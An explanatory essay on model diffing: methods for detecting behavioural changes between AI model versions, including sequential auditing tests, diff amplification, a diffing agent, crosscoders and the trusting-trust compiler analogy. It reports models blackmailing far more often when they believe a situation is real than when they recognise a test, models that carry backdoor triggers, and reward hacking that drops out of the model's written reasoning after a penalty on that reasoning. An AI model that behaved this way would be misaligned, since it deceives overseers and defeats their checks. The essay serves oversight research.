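Overall scores don't show whether two models fail on the same scenarios. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, resistance to oversight and other behaviour. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on most others, which suggests that a weak model will seldom do well on a kind of behaviour that a strong one handles badly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell short on 10.0% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 on 12.9%, so the share on which both fell short could be anything from zero to 10.0%. Comparing the two models could therefore expose all of Claude's failures or none of them. The totals guarantee some overlap only when models are weak enough that their failure rates add up to more than 100%. Two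 Mistral models fell short on 57.2% and 55.4% of scenarios, so both must have failed on at least 12.6%.

Some of the records needed to measure shared misbehaviour exist. *Coding or Cheating?* lists the cheating it observed for each model on each task, but covers only 20 tasks with three runs per model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected the responses of up to 192 models to individual items in eight safety benchmarks. These could be used to calculate correlations between pairs of models, but the study estimated the difficulty of each item instead. It dropped every item on which all the models scored the same, because such items don't help distinguish between models. This would have removed any item that every model failed, and comparing the models could not reveal those failures.

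## Comparing a model with its predecessor or base

Suppose a company's customer-service model hides its own mistakes in 2% of conversations. The company trains it on new examples of good service. Afterwards the model still hides its mistakes at the same rate, and in another 1% of conversations it promises refunds that the company doesn't give. Comparing the two versions on enough conversations can reveal the refund promises, because only the newer version makes them, but not the hidden mistakes, because both versions hide them equally often.

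The comparison isolates the effect of the new training only if everything else stays the same, including the instructions, the tools and the temperature. It covers only the training done since the reference version. If the company's second release introduced a fault, comparing the fourth release with the third will not expose it. Comparing the fourth with the first could, but it would also show every change the company intended.

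Developers need such comparisons because training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. Reading the data beforehand doesn't always reveal the risk, because in subliminal learning even lists of numbers generated by one model can pass a trait to another model trained on them.

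### Testing for a shift in a known behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant for a developer who keeps fine-tuning a model after it has passed its safety tests, or a regulator who has certified a model and can afterwards only send it prompts. Either must first choose a behaviour and find a way to score it from 0 to 1. Most of the experiments measured toxicity, using a classifier that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.

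The test works like a series of bets that the two versions differ. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeats four steps:

1. Send a new prompt to both versions and score the two responses.
2. Convert each score to a value f, using a small neural network trained only on the scores from earlier prompts. The network learns to give high values to scores typical of the old version and low values to scores typical of the new one.
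3. Multiply the stake by (1 + f(old score) − f(new score)) / e^ε. The tolerance, ε, is the amount of change that the tester is willing to ignore.
4. Report a shift if the stake has reached 1 divided by the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a risk of 5%, the stake must reach 20. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores and continue.

Suppose the tolerance is zero and the network gives polite responses a value of 0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. Each prompt then multiplies the stake by 1.4 if only the new version's response is toxic, by 0.6 if only the old version's is, and by 1 otherwise. If only the new version is toxic on 20% of prompts and only the old one on 5%, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 72 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.03, it will take about 255.

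If the two versions behave alike, each is equally likely to be the toxic one, and the multiplier averages 1. No betting strategy then makes money on average, and by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm, whereas each extra check raises that risk in an ordinary significance test.

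The same guarantee covers changes within the tolerance ε. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average of f(old score) − f(new score) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. If it is greater than ε, the test will eventually detect the change, provided the network learns well enough from the scores.

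The researchers tested how many prompts this takes on three open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral). They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each. They then compared every checkpoint with the original model, using zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per test. For Llama 3, almost 80% of the tests detected a difference even in the checkpoints closest to the original, and differences in more distant checkpoints took fewer prompts to detect. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

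In a second experiment, the researchers looked for side effects by training five copies of Llama 3 on ordinary language tasks such as translation and labelling parts of speech. All five became more toxic on average. The worst, which was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a copy deliberately trained to refuse less.

A tolerance of zero would be too strict for this test, because even a change in sampling settings shifts the scores. When the researchers raised the original model's temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 and changed two other settings, its distance from its usual behaviour was 0.0038. With that as the tolerance, the test still detected all five fine-tunes. Detection became less frequent as the researchers raised the tolerance towards each fine-tune's estimated distance.

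Choosing a tolerance is difficult because these distances have no everyday meaning and are hard to estimate. For two of the Llama checkpoints, the estimated distance kept growing until the researchers had used their whole collection of prompts. For one fine-tune, at two tolerance settings, three of 24 tests raised an alarm even though the estimated distance was within the tolerance. This could be due to chance or to a poor estimate of the distance.

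Tolerated changes can also add up. If each of ten releases differs from the one before by slightly less than the tolerance, the tenth may differ from the certified version by almost ten times the tolerance without triggering an alarm. A regulator should keep comparing each new release with the certified version as well as with the previous release.

The test detects improvements as readily as faults. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. They set the tolerance to how much Llama 3's scores changed when they added worked examples to the prompt. In nearly all of 32 runs, the test detected a shift after only 100 prompts, because Aya's translations were much better.

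The test will miss some faults even when the scoring is accurate. It compares the overall spread of scores, so a change in which prompts receive bad answers may not affect the result. Suppose the old version insults people who ask about football and the new one insults people who ask about religion, equally badly and equally often. The two sets of scores would look the same. The researchers also point out that nobody has a good scoring method for some of the most serious behaviours, such as deception. They add that the test isn't meant for faults that appear only in isolated circumstances. If a fault affects one response in 10,000, a test with 2,000 prompts has an 18% chance of including at least one example.

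### Exaggerating what the training did

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 report by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, describes a way to make rare effects of training more common. It uses the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token. At each step, the tester obtains these scores from the model before and after training and combines them:

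amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The tester chooses the multiplier α, a positive number. The software draws a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. The resulting text is what a model might write if training had pushed it further in the same direction.

Suppose a user asks about a fever that has lasted a week, and the model's next word can only be "See", which would begin advice to see a doctor, or "Ignore", which would begin advice to ignore the fever.

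| | Before training | After training | Amplified, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "See" | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Score for "Ignore" | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of "Ignore" | 0.09% | 1.8% | 27% |

With α = 0.3, the probability would be 4.3%. A small α can have a large effect on a whole answer, because the changes multiply from token to token. If training doubled the probability of each of ten unlikely tokens in a harmful sentence, amplification with α = 0.3 would make that sentence about eight times as likely as it was after training.

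If the model had already scored "Ignore" at 3 and "See" at 7 before training, the differences would be zero and amplification would change nothing, however large α is. The method therefore has no effect on faults inherited from the earlier model.

Goodfire tried the method on a mild form of emergent misalignment. Earlier experiments had usually trained models entirely on bad examples, but in practice a training set is more likely to contain a few bad examples among mostly good ones. Aranguri and McGrath mixed good and bad medical advice in various proportions and fine-tuned a small Llama model on each mixture. They then asked the models an unrelated question from a user who has had enough of her husband and wants to know what to do, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

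When 5% of the advice was bad, one answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised that to one in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 90 amplified answers, compared with about 30,000 ordinary ones. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers between 10 and 300 times more common, and it helped most when bad advice was rare.

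The judge seems to have defined harm broadly. One of the published answers tells the user to get a gun, but another suggests trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. The researchers also chose a question that had brought out emergent misalignment in earlier work. Amplification reduces the number of samples a tester needs for a given prompt, but the tester still has to find a prompt where the training made some difference.

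Developers could also use the method to get early warning of what a training run will do. Aranguri and McGrath studied a reinforcement learning run on OLMo 2, a small open model, and tested it with a request for a cruel remark about a birthday party. The model refused all 50,000 times before the run and complied about once in 100 times after it. After 5% of the run, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. This needed an α of 20 because the scores had barely changed so early in training. The right value depends on the size of the change, and too high a value makes the text incoherent.

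In this case the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one. Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how common a behaviour is and recommends it only for finding behaviours, which the tester should then confirm by other means. Some of the amplified model's answers may never come from the finished model, so a developer who stopped a training run because of amplified answers alone might be reacting to a fault that the finished model would not have had.

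Goodfire's last experiment involved a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The model had learned to repeat a hateful phrase whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. On prompts without the marker, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and with α = 1 it appeared in one in 50. A tester could therefore discover the phrase without knowing the trigger. But this model occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger even before the change in α, and Aranguri and McGrath note that a model with a perfect backdoor never would.

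Amplification requires the scores for every token, and the two models must use the same list of tokens. A developer comparing two checkpoints can meet both requirements, but a regulator who can only send prompts can usually meet neither and would have to rely on the models' responses.

### An auditor that writes its own prompts

In both of these methods, the tester chooses the prompts. In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind had another model choose them, which they call a diffing agent. The agent starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, such as writing a haiku or solving an equation, and may then try any prompts. It has ten turns, and in each it can request up to five responses per prompt from each of two models. It sees the responses but not the models' reasoning.

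The instructions tell the agent to assume that the two models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. They warn that one model can answer the same prompt in different ways, that small samples mislead and that people tend to notice evidence that supports their guesses. When the agent suspects a difference, it has to try new prompts, including some that might disprove its suspicion. It then reports what the difference is and when it occurs, or that it found none.

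The team first had the agent compare a model with itself, so that any reported difference would be false. They describe the rate of false reports as low and think that having a separate agent do the final check would reduce it further. This control matters more here than for Richter and colleagues' test, because no theorem limits the agent's false alarms. The agent's instructions require evidence at the 5% significance level. Even if it applied that level perfectly, 50 runs on identical models would produce two or three false reports on average, and an agent that tries many guesses in each run could easily produce more.

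The researchers then gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction that applied only to some prompts. In one test, the model had to reply in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent reported that the model did this for prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which is nearly the same condition. The agent was generally better at identifying what the model did differently than at working out when. In another test, the trigger was a spelling mistake, and none of the 50 starting requests contained one. In one run of that test, the agent missed the hidden instruction and instead reported that the two models answered differently when asked whether they were Gemini.

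To test whether the second model helped, the team ran a nearly identical agent that could question only the altered model. This agent often noticed blatant oddities, such as avoiding the letter "e", so the researchers used subtler ones for the comparison. They made the model's answers about 10% longer, reversed its choice between plain text and mathematical notation, or switched its code indentation between four spaces and two. The agent with both models almost always did better. Programmers use both indentation styles, so two spaces look odd only to someone who knows that the original model uses four.

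In one of the published examples, only the agent with one model reported that the model used very few names in its stories, calling its dogs and cats Barnaby and its vampires and chefs Elias. The altered model was the original with some of its answers rewritten, so both versions presumably had this habit, and comparing them would have hidden it. An overseer who wants to find inherited faults as well as new ones should also audit the new model on its own.

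### Differences between real releases

The Google DeepMind team also compared successive releases of Gemini. Each pair of models produced nearly 50 reported differences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the three most interesting. The researchers write that the differences held up in spot checks. The table gives five examples.

| Releases | Situation | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Request for help with serious violence | Refused, and often added a suicide helpline that nobody had asked for | Refused briefly, and gave a helpline only if the user mentioned self-harm |
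| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Request for a fast way to calculate Fibonacci numbers | Used one standard algorithm | Used a different standard algorithm |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Potentially unsafe requests | Always refused with a short stock phrase | Sometimes complied, and otherwise explained the refusal and offered alternatives |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Request for text of an exact length | Often missed the length | Met it every time |
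| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Stories about a brave worker | Varied the heroes' names and sexes | Made every hero a man, often called Elias Thorne |

None of these differences is clearly misalignment. Better control of length is an improvement, and the choice of algorithm makes no difference to the user. The repetitive stories are a defect, but probably not a dangerous one. The change in Flash-Lite's refusals is the one a safety team would want to investigate, because the newer model may have stopped refusing harmless requests or started helping with dangerous ones. The comparison shows that the boundary has moved, but someone would have to read the requests to decide whether Google wanted that change.

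That is one potentially serious difference among the nine Gemini 3.1 Pro selected from the three pairs. Because it picked the most interesting findings, it could have left out a dull but important one.

### When the agent finds the wrong differences

The agent failed a test that more closely resembles a search for misalignment. Other researchers had fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 to assume that every user is a woman and to answer accordingly, for example when asked what to wear to a wedding. The Google DeepMind team had the agent compare the fine-tuned model with the original. The agent reported several differences, but none concerned the user's sex.

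The differences it did report seemed to be real. The fine-tune wrote a single short paragraph where the original gave long answers with headings and bullet points. When a user asked for medical help, the fine-tune left out the original's explanation that it was an AI and could not give medical advice. On coding problems and puzzles, it gave only the final answer without the original's explanation, sometimes ignoring explicit formatting requests.

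The researchers attribute this result to the fine-tune. They suspect that such training usually has side effects that make the model slightly worse, and that some of these are easier to notice than the intended change. Ordinary tests of ability might have revealed the same damage. The researchers examined only one fine-tune of this kind.

Their explanation is plausible, and it would be a good reason not to use this fine-tune as a benchmark. But a developer looking for misalignment between two releases faces the same problem, because real training also changes many things at once. The agent had done well with hidden instructions partly because the researchers had kept the two models identical in every other respect, so almost any difference it found came from those instructions.

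The number of harmless differences matters because each run ends with at most one report. If an agent followed up a dangerous difference in only 1% of runs because other differences were more obvious, there would be about a 40% chance of it being reported at least once in 50 runs. The agent also has to think of a prompt that reveals the difference. Few of the 50 starting requests are on topics where the user's sex would change the answer, and only one is about what the user is wearing.

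An overseer could give later runs a list of the differences already found and tell them to look for others. This would stop the agent from repeatedly reporting the same difference, such as shorter paragraphs. The overseer could also direct the agent towards situations where misalignment would matter, such as a task with a faulty test, but this gives up some of the advantage of not having to know what to look for.

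A developer can also reduce the number of harmless differences by comparing versions with less training between them. The Google DeepMind team suggests using the agent to study the full effect of a single dataset or set of reinforcement-learning tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Knowing what caused a change would help a developer decide whether to worry about it. For example, a developer doesn't need to investigate further if a model starts giving shorter answers because the training rewarded brevity.

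### Comparing what a model does with what it writes

Comparing the written reasoning of two checkpoints can mislead an overseer, even when both come from the same training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This gave the model a reason to stop writing about shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them.

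*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares the beginning and end of one small training run, not Gemini 4 Argon and an earlier Gemini. The run was not part of any model Google released. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention at all rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

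The last two percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's attempts. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the beginning became 1,260 at the end. The number the model did not mention would then have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, or 10%. The 61% fall is much larger because it is a fall in words, and a model can use fewer of them while still admitting to a hack.

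An overseer who only searched both checkpoints' reasoning for mentions of hacking would have concluded that the model was improving, just as someone who tracked only crashes would have misjudged LLVM. Comparing the solutions would have shown that the model was getting worse. In a similar run where the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

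A penalty can have a similar effect even if it isn't aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained models on tasks that they could cheat on. Some of the runs included a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from writing text that its reference version would be unlikely to write. With the penalty, the model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the task. An overseer comparing the two versions' reasoning would probably have seen little change, because the penalty had discouraged the new version from writing differently from the old one.

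Overseers should therefore compare what the versions did, such as the files they changed and the commands they ran, before comparing how they explained it. The explanations can still be informative. If the later version's work shows more signs of cheating but its reasoning mentions cheating less, the training may have taught it to leave cheating out of its reasoning.

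## Differences that ordinary outputs do not show

LLVM 2.8 miscompiled only about two in a million of Yang and colleagues' random programs. Bugs this rare are hard to find, but a compiler works the same way whether or not it is being tested. A language model, however, may recognise a test and behave differently, or misbehave only when a prompt contains a rare trigger. Two versions can then agree on every test prompt and still differ in use, which breaks the assumption that the test inputs will expose the fault.

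### Triggers that random prompts miss

Suppose a customer-service model reveals other customers' addresses whenever a prompt has some unusual property, and one prompt in a million has it. The previous release doesn't do this. A tester sends the same n random prompts to both releases. The chance that at least one of them has the property is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a model reveals addresses in response to one prompt in a million, the chance of seeing this at least once in testing is 1% with 10,000 prompts, 9.5% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. Reaching 95% takes about 3 million prompts, as it does for Knight's one-in-a-million fault. If customers send the model 10 million prompts a day, it will reveal addresses about ten times a day.

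Prompts without the property provide no evidence about this fault, however many there are, because a faulty release and a sound one would answer them alike. Agreement is evidence against the fault only to the extent that the test was likely to include a prompt with the property. If the tester initially gives the fault a 10% probability, agreement on 10,000 prompts should lower that only to 9.9%, and agreement on 3 million should lower it to about 0.6%.

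These figures assume that the test prompts resemble ordinary use. If none of the tester's prompts can have the property, the probability stays at 10% no matter how many the tester runs. Amplifying the difference between the two releases would not help either if the trigger works perfectly.

Software has had faults of this kind for decades. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a hidden administrator account that a Borland developer added to a database program around 1994. Anyone who knew its name and password had full control of the database, and users could not change or delete the account. Every public version contained it until 2001. A tester who compared two of those versions would have seen them accept and reject the same logins, because both had the account and no ordinary test would have tried it. A second database program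 built from the same code had it too. Programmers discovered the account within six months of Borland publishing the source code. The founder of the original project thought somebody had added it without malice, to let one part of the program communicate with another.

Someone who hides a trigger on purpose has a reason to make it rare because, as Wheeler points out, a trigger that goes off at the wrong time makes discovery more likely.

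### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test needs no special trigger to misbehave. It misbehaves when nobody seems to be testing it, so an obvious test would not reveal the problem, however many prompts it included.

In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it believed the situation was real and 6.5% when it believed it was being tested. Suppose two releases both have these rates, and the difference between the rates is due entirely to what they believe. The older release mistakes the test for a real situation 90% of the time, and the newer one 10% of the time. The older release would use blackmail in about 50% of test runs and the newer one in about 11%. A tester would see a large improvement, although both releases would behave identically in a situation they believed was real. If both recognised the test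 equally often, the tester would see no difference, and both would look safer than they are.

To find faults like these, an overseer needs a comparison that doesn't depend on triggering the behaviour. Software engineers have such a comparison for a particularly well-hidden kind of malicious code.

### A compiler that reinserts its own malicious code

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use an existing version of the compiler to build the next one. Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out in 1974 that this lets malicious code survive in a compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the problem famous in a 1984 lecture.

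Thompson altered a C compiler in two ways. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret way in. When it compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. He could then delete the alterations from the source. Readers of the source would find nothing wrong, but rebuilding the compiler from it would produce another malicious compiler. Wheeler's earlier paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), reports that Thompson used the compiler against another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

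Wheeler says it is "extremely unlikely" that comparing this compiler's output with another compiler's on random programs would reveal the attack, because the compiler behaves normally on everything except the programs it recognises.

The alternative is diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer proposed in a short online post in 1998 and Wheeler developed. The tester needs the suspect compiler A, its source code S and an unrelated compiler T, and takes three steps:

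1. Compile S with T. The result is a new compiler that should behave as S specifies. Its machine instructions will differ from A's, because T translates source code in its own way.
2. Compile S again, using the new compiler from step 1.
3. Compare the result of step 2 with A, bit for bit.

If c(S, T) stands for the result of compiling S with T, the check is whether:

A = c(S, c(S, T))

The files should match because two programs with different instructions can still produce the same output. If two C compilers each translate a program that prints 2 + 2, the translations will differ, but both will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is another compiler. If A is exactly what S describes, A and the new compiler should turn S into the same file. If A contains malicious code missing from S, the rebuilt file will lack that code and the files won't match.

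The tester doesn't need to guess the trigger, or even run A, because the comparison covers every instruction in the file, including any that would run on only one login in a million.

### What the check assumes

The second compiler, T, must interpret every construct in S as S requires, and it must not contain malicious code that reacts to S in the same way as the suspect compiler. It may be slow or have other faults. Wheeler suggests using a compiler written long before the suspect one, since its author is unlikely to have prepared an attack on a program that did not yet exist.

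The build must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same file. Timestamps, random choices and leftover data in memory can all prevent a match. Wheeler therefore recommends compiling S with A first, to see whether A can reproduce itself. A compiler that fails this test isn't ready for the full check. But passing it proves little, because Thompson's malicious compiler would also reproduce itself.

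These assumptions are weaker than those of N-version programming. Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's results don't undermine the method, because the second compiler only has to compile one program correctly, and two teams are very unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident. Both compilers could still make the same innocent mistake on S, which the comparison would miss.

Wheeler formally proves that, under the stated assumptions, a match means the compiler corresponds to its source. The source may still contain malicious code, but people can then find that code by reading the source.

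Wheeler tested the method on two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. It confirmed the first and detected the corruption in the second. It also raised a false alarm on tcc, a small C compiler with no known malicious code, when the files did not match. One cause was a bug that made tcc choose longer but equivalent forms of some instructions. The other was that tcc stored ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes and never set the last two. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the files were identical.

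### Why retraining is not an equivalent check

A developer might hope to check a language model in the same way, treating its training data and training program as the source and its parameters as the compiled file. The developer would then train the model again and compare the two sets of parameters.

A developer with enough control over the random choices, the order of the data and the rounding might reproduce a training run exactly. But this corresponds to using the suspect compiler to compile itself. If something in the data taught the model to misbehave on a trigger, the second run would teach it the same thing, and the parameters would match.

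Training a model with a different program or on different processors would not produce a matching file. Small rounding differences accumulate over many updates, and a different random starting point changes the parameters throughout. The same problem arises with compilers after the first step of Wheeler's method, when the new compiler's instructions differ from the suspect's. The second step solves the problem because compilers that behave alike produce the same file from the same source code. Models have no such second step, since running a trained model does not produce its own parameters.

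Even a perfect match would help less with models than with compilers. A person can learn what a compiler will do by reading its source, but the experiments on subliminal learning showed that nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its training data.

Comparing files bit for bit is modestly useful because it can show whether the parameters a company deployed are the ones it tested, which would reveal tampering in between. To compare two models with different parameters, researchers have to look for similar patterns in their activations, the internal numbers that probes are also used to examine.

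### One set of features for two models

Here, a feature is a pattern in a model's activations that appears when the text has some property, such as being written in legal language. Only a few of a model's many features are active at once. A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that learns one set of features for two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

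Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder converts their activations into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. It then tries to reconstruct each model's activations from that list:

- Model A's activations ≈ a constant + f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …
- Model B's activations ≈ a constant + f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

The strengths are the same in both lines, but each feature has its own vector (a list of numbers) for each model. Training makes the reconstructions as accurate as possible while keeping most strengths at zero. Afterwards the researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors:

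share of model A = |a| / (|a| + |b|)

If both lengths are 3, the share is 0.5 and the feature belongs to both models. If they are 3 and 0.1, the share is 0.97 and the feature belongs mainly to model A.

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare a million features from the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those only in the base model and those only in the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, less than 0.5% of the total. This suggested that a reviewer could examine a short list of changes instead of a whole model. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning, and the researchers said they had picked their examples by hand. They also did not test whether the crosscoder could find a planted behaviour, or report how often the differences it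 found were spurious.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why features exclusive to one model were hard to interpret. These features tended to respond to several unrelated things and to be active on a lot of text.

### Shared features that look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared two small versions of Google's Gemma 2, a base model and a fine-tune for conversation. The original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the conversational model, but most of them failed a test of whether they were really absent from the base model.

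The cause was the penalty that keeps features sparse. In the original crosscoder, each active feature adds a penalty proportional to f × (|a| + |b|), which can mislead in two ways.

The penalty used to train a crosscoder sometimes removes a weak feature from one model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a true length of s in one model. If the crosscoder gives it length b, the reconstruction error and the penalty add up to (s − b)² + λb, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This sum is lowest at b = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a feature of length 1 in the conversational model shrinks to 0.8, but if its length in the base model is 0.15, it disappears there. The feature then looks new in the conversational model, although the base model had a weaker form of it.

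The penalty also allows the crosscoder to split one feature into two. If both models have a feature of length 1, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for the conversational model and one for the base model, also add 2 in total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and a reviewer who sees the split version would count two differences where there are none.

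To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues measured how well a feature's vector from the conversational model explained each model's activations, then divided the base model's result by the conversational model's. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the conversational model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed, which reveals splitting, and for the part it had missed, which reveals shrinkage.

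The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, called BatchTopK. It drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, here an average of 100 at a time. Shrinking a weak vector to zero no longer reduces the training loss, and splitting a feature uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the features that this crosscoder assigned only to the conversational model passed the test.

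The new features were also easier to interpret. One activated when a user stated something false, and another when a user asked about the model's own feelings. Several concerned refusals, including one that activated on an insulting remark about French people but not on a question about building a bomb. The crosscoder therefore separated reasons for refusing that might produce similar outputs.

To test whether these features affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the conversational model. They ranked the 3,176 most exclusive features from the new crosscoder. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first few words of an answer, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the important features.

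Using all the new crosscoder's features, including the shared ones, closed 59% of the gap over whole answers, while the information it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. An overseer who read every exclusive feature could therefore still miss a large part of what fine-tuning had changed. The experiment shows that the correction removes many false differences, but it contained no planted fault, so it does not show that the correction would find misalignment.

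### Models with different architectures

A developer's next model often has a new architecture, which is how a network's parts are arranged. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. They also divided the crosscoder's features into three groups before training. One group can only help reconstruct model A's activations, another can only help with model B's, and the third can help with both.

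Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new crosscoder on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The data contained 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than the standard design did, but it usually also raised more false alarms. Some false alarms were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, since a reviewer can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a difference that the crosscoder missed.

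They then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reserving 6,553 features for each. A language model described each feature, and 9,262 of the 13,106 descriptions were clear enough for another model to recognise matching text. Claude picked out 602 features that might matter for safety or ideology. Most of these concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Some subjects appeared on both models' lists, so part of the apparent difference may be the same concept counted twice.

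A few features did correspond to real differences. One in Qwen concerned topics politically sensitive in China. The researchers tested it by steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square without steering. It wrote propaganda when they strengthened the feature and answered more truthfully when they weakened it. A feature in Llama made the model assert American superiority.

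Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political differences because of earlier research. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found an unexpected feature that controls copyright-based refusals. When they strengthened it, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the best evidence here that comparing models' internals can reveal a difference nobody was looking for, although asking both models for song lyrics would also have revealed it.

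The results varied between training runs. The researchers trained five of the new crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, two of them with fewer reserved features.

| Feature | Model | Runs that found it, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 |
| Chinese lending and "debt traps" | Qwen | 3 |
| Political status of Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 |
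| Relations between Taiwan and China | Qwen | 2 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | 1 |

If each crosscoder training run has a 40% chance of finding a feature, three runs will all miss it about 22% of the time. An auditor should therefore train several crosscoders before concluding that a difference is absent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method marks as exclusive do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They don't give an exact rate of spurious differences for real models, because nobody knows the true list of differences. The rate can't be inferred from the number of exclusive features, since the researchers choose that number in advance. A crosscoder of this kind would presumably fill many of the places reserved for exclusive features even if it compared two copies of one model. That comparison would be a worthwhile control, and Google DeepMind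 ran such a control for its diffing agent.

In early experiments, the method also had trouble with a base model and its fine-tuned version. It may therefore work less well on closely related versions, where an overseer would expect the fewest harmless differences.

### Whether internals reveal a rare trigger

There is some evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in activations. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, earlier comparisons of base models with their fine-tunes revealed mechanisms behind emergent misalignment and behind "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave on a trigger. The researchers in those studies had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. An auditor who doesn't know would have to pick the important feature out of thousands. Anthropic also used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour related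 to recognising tests emerged.

Comparing the internals of two releases can help even when their outputs match. Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature in the new release that is active on an odd phrase in ordinary web text. The tester can put that phrase into a few prompts and see what each release does, instead of waiting for it to turn up among millions of random prompts. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using crosscoders this way, to produce hypotheses that other tests then confirm or reject.

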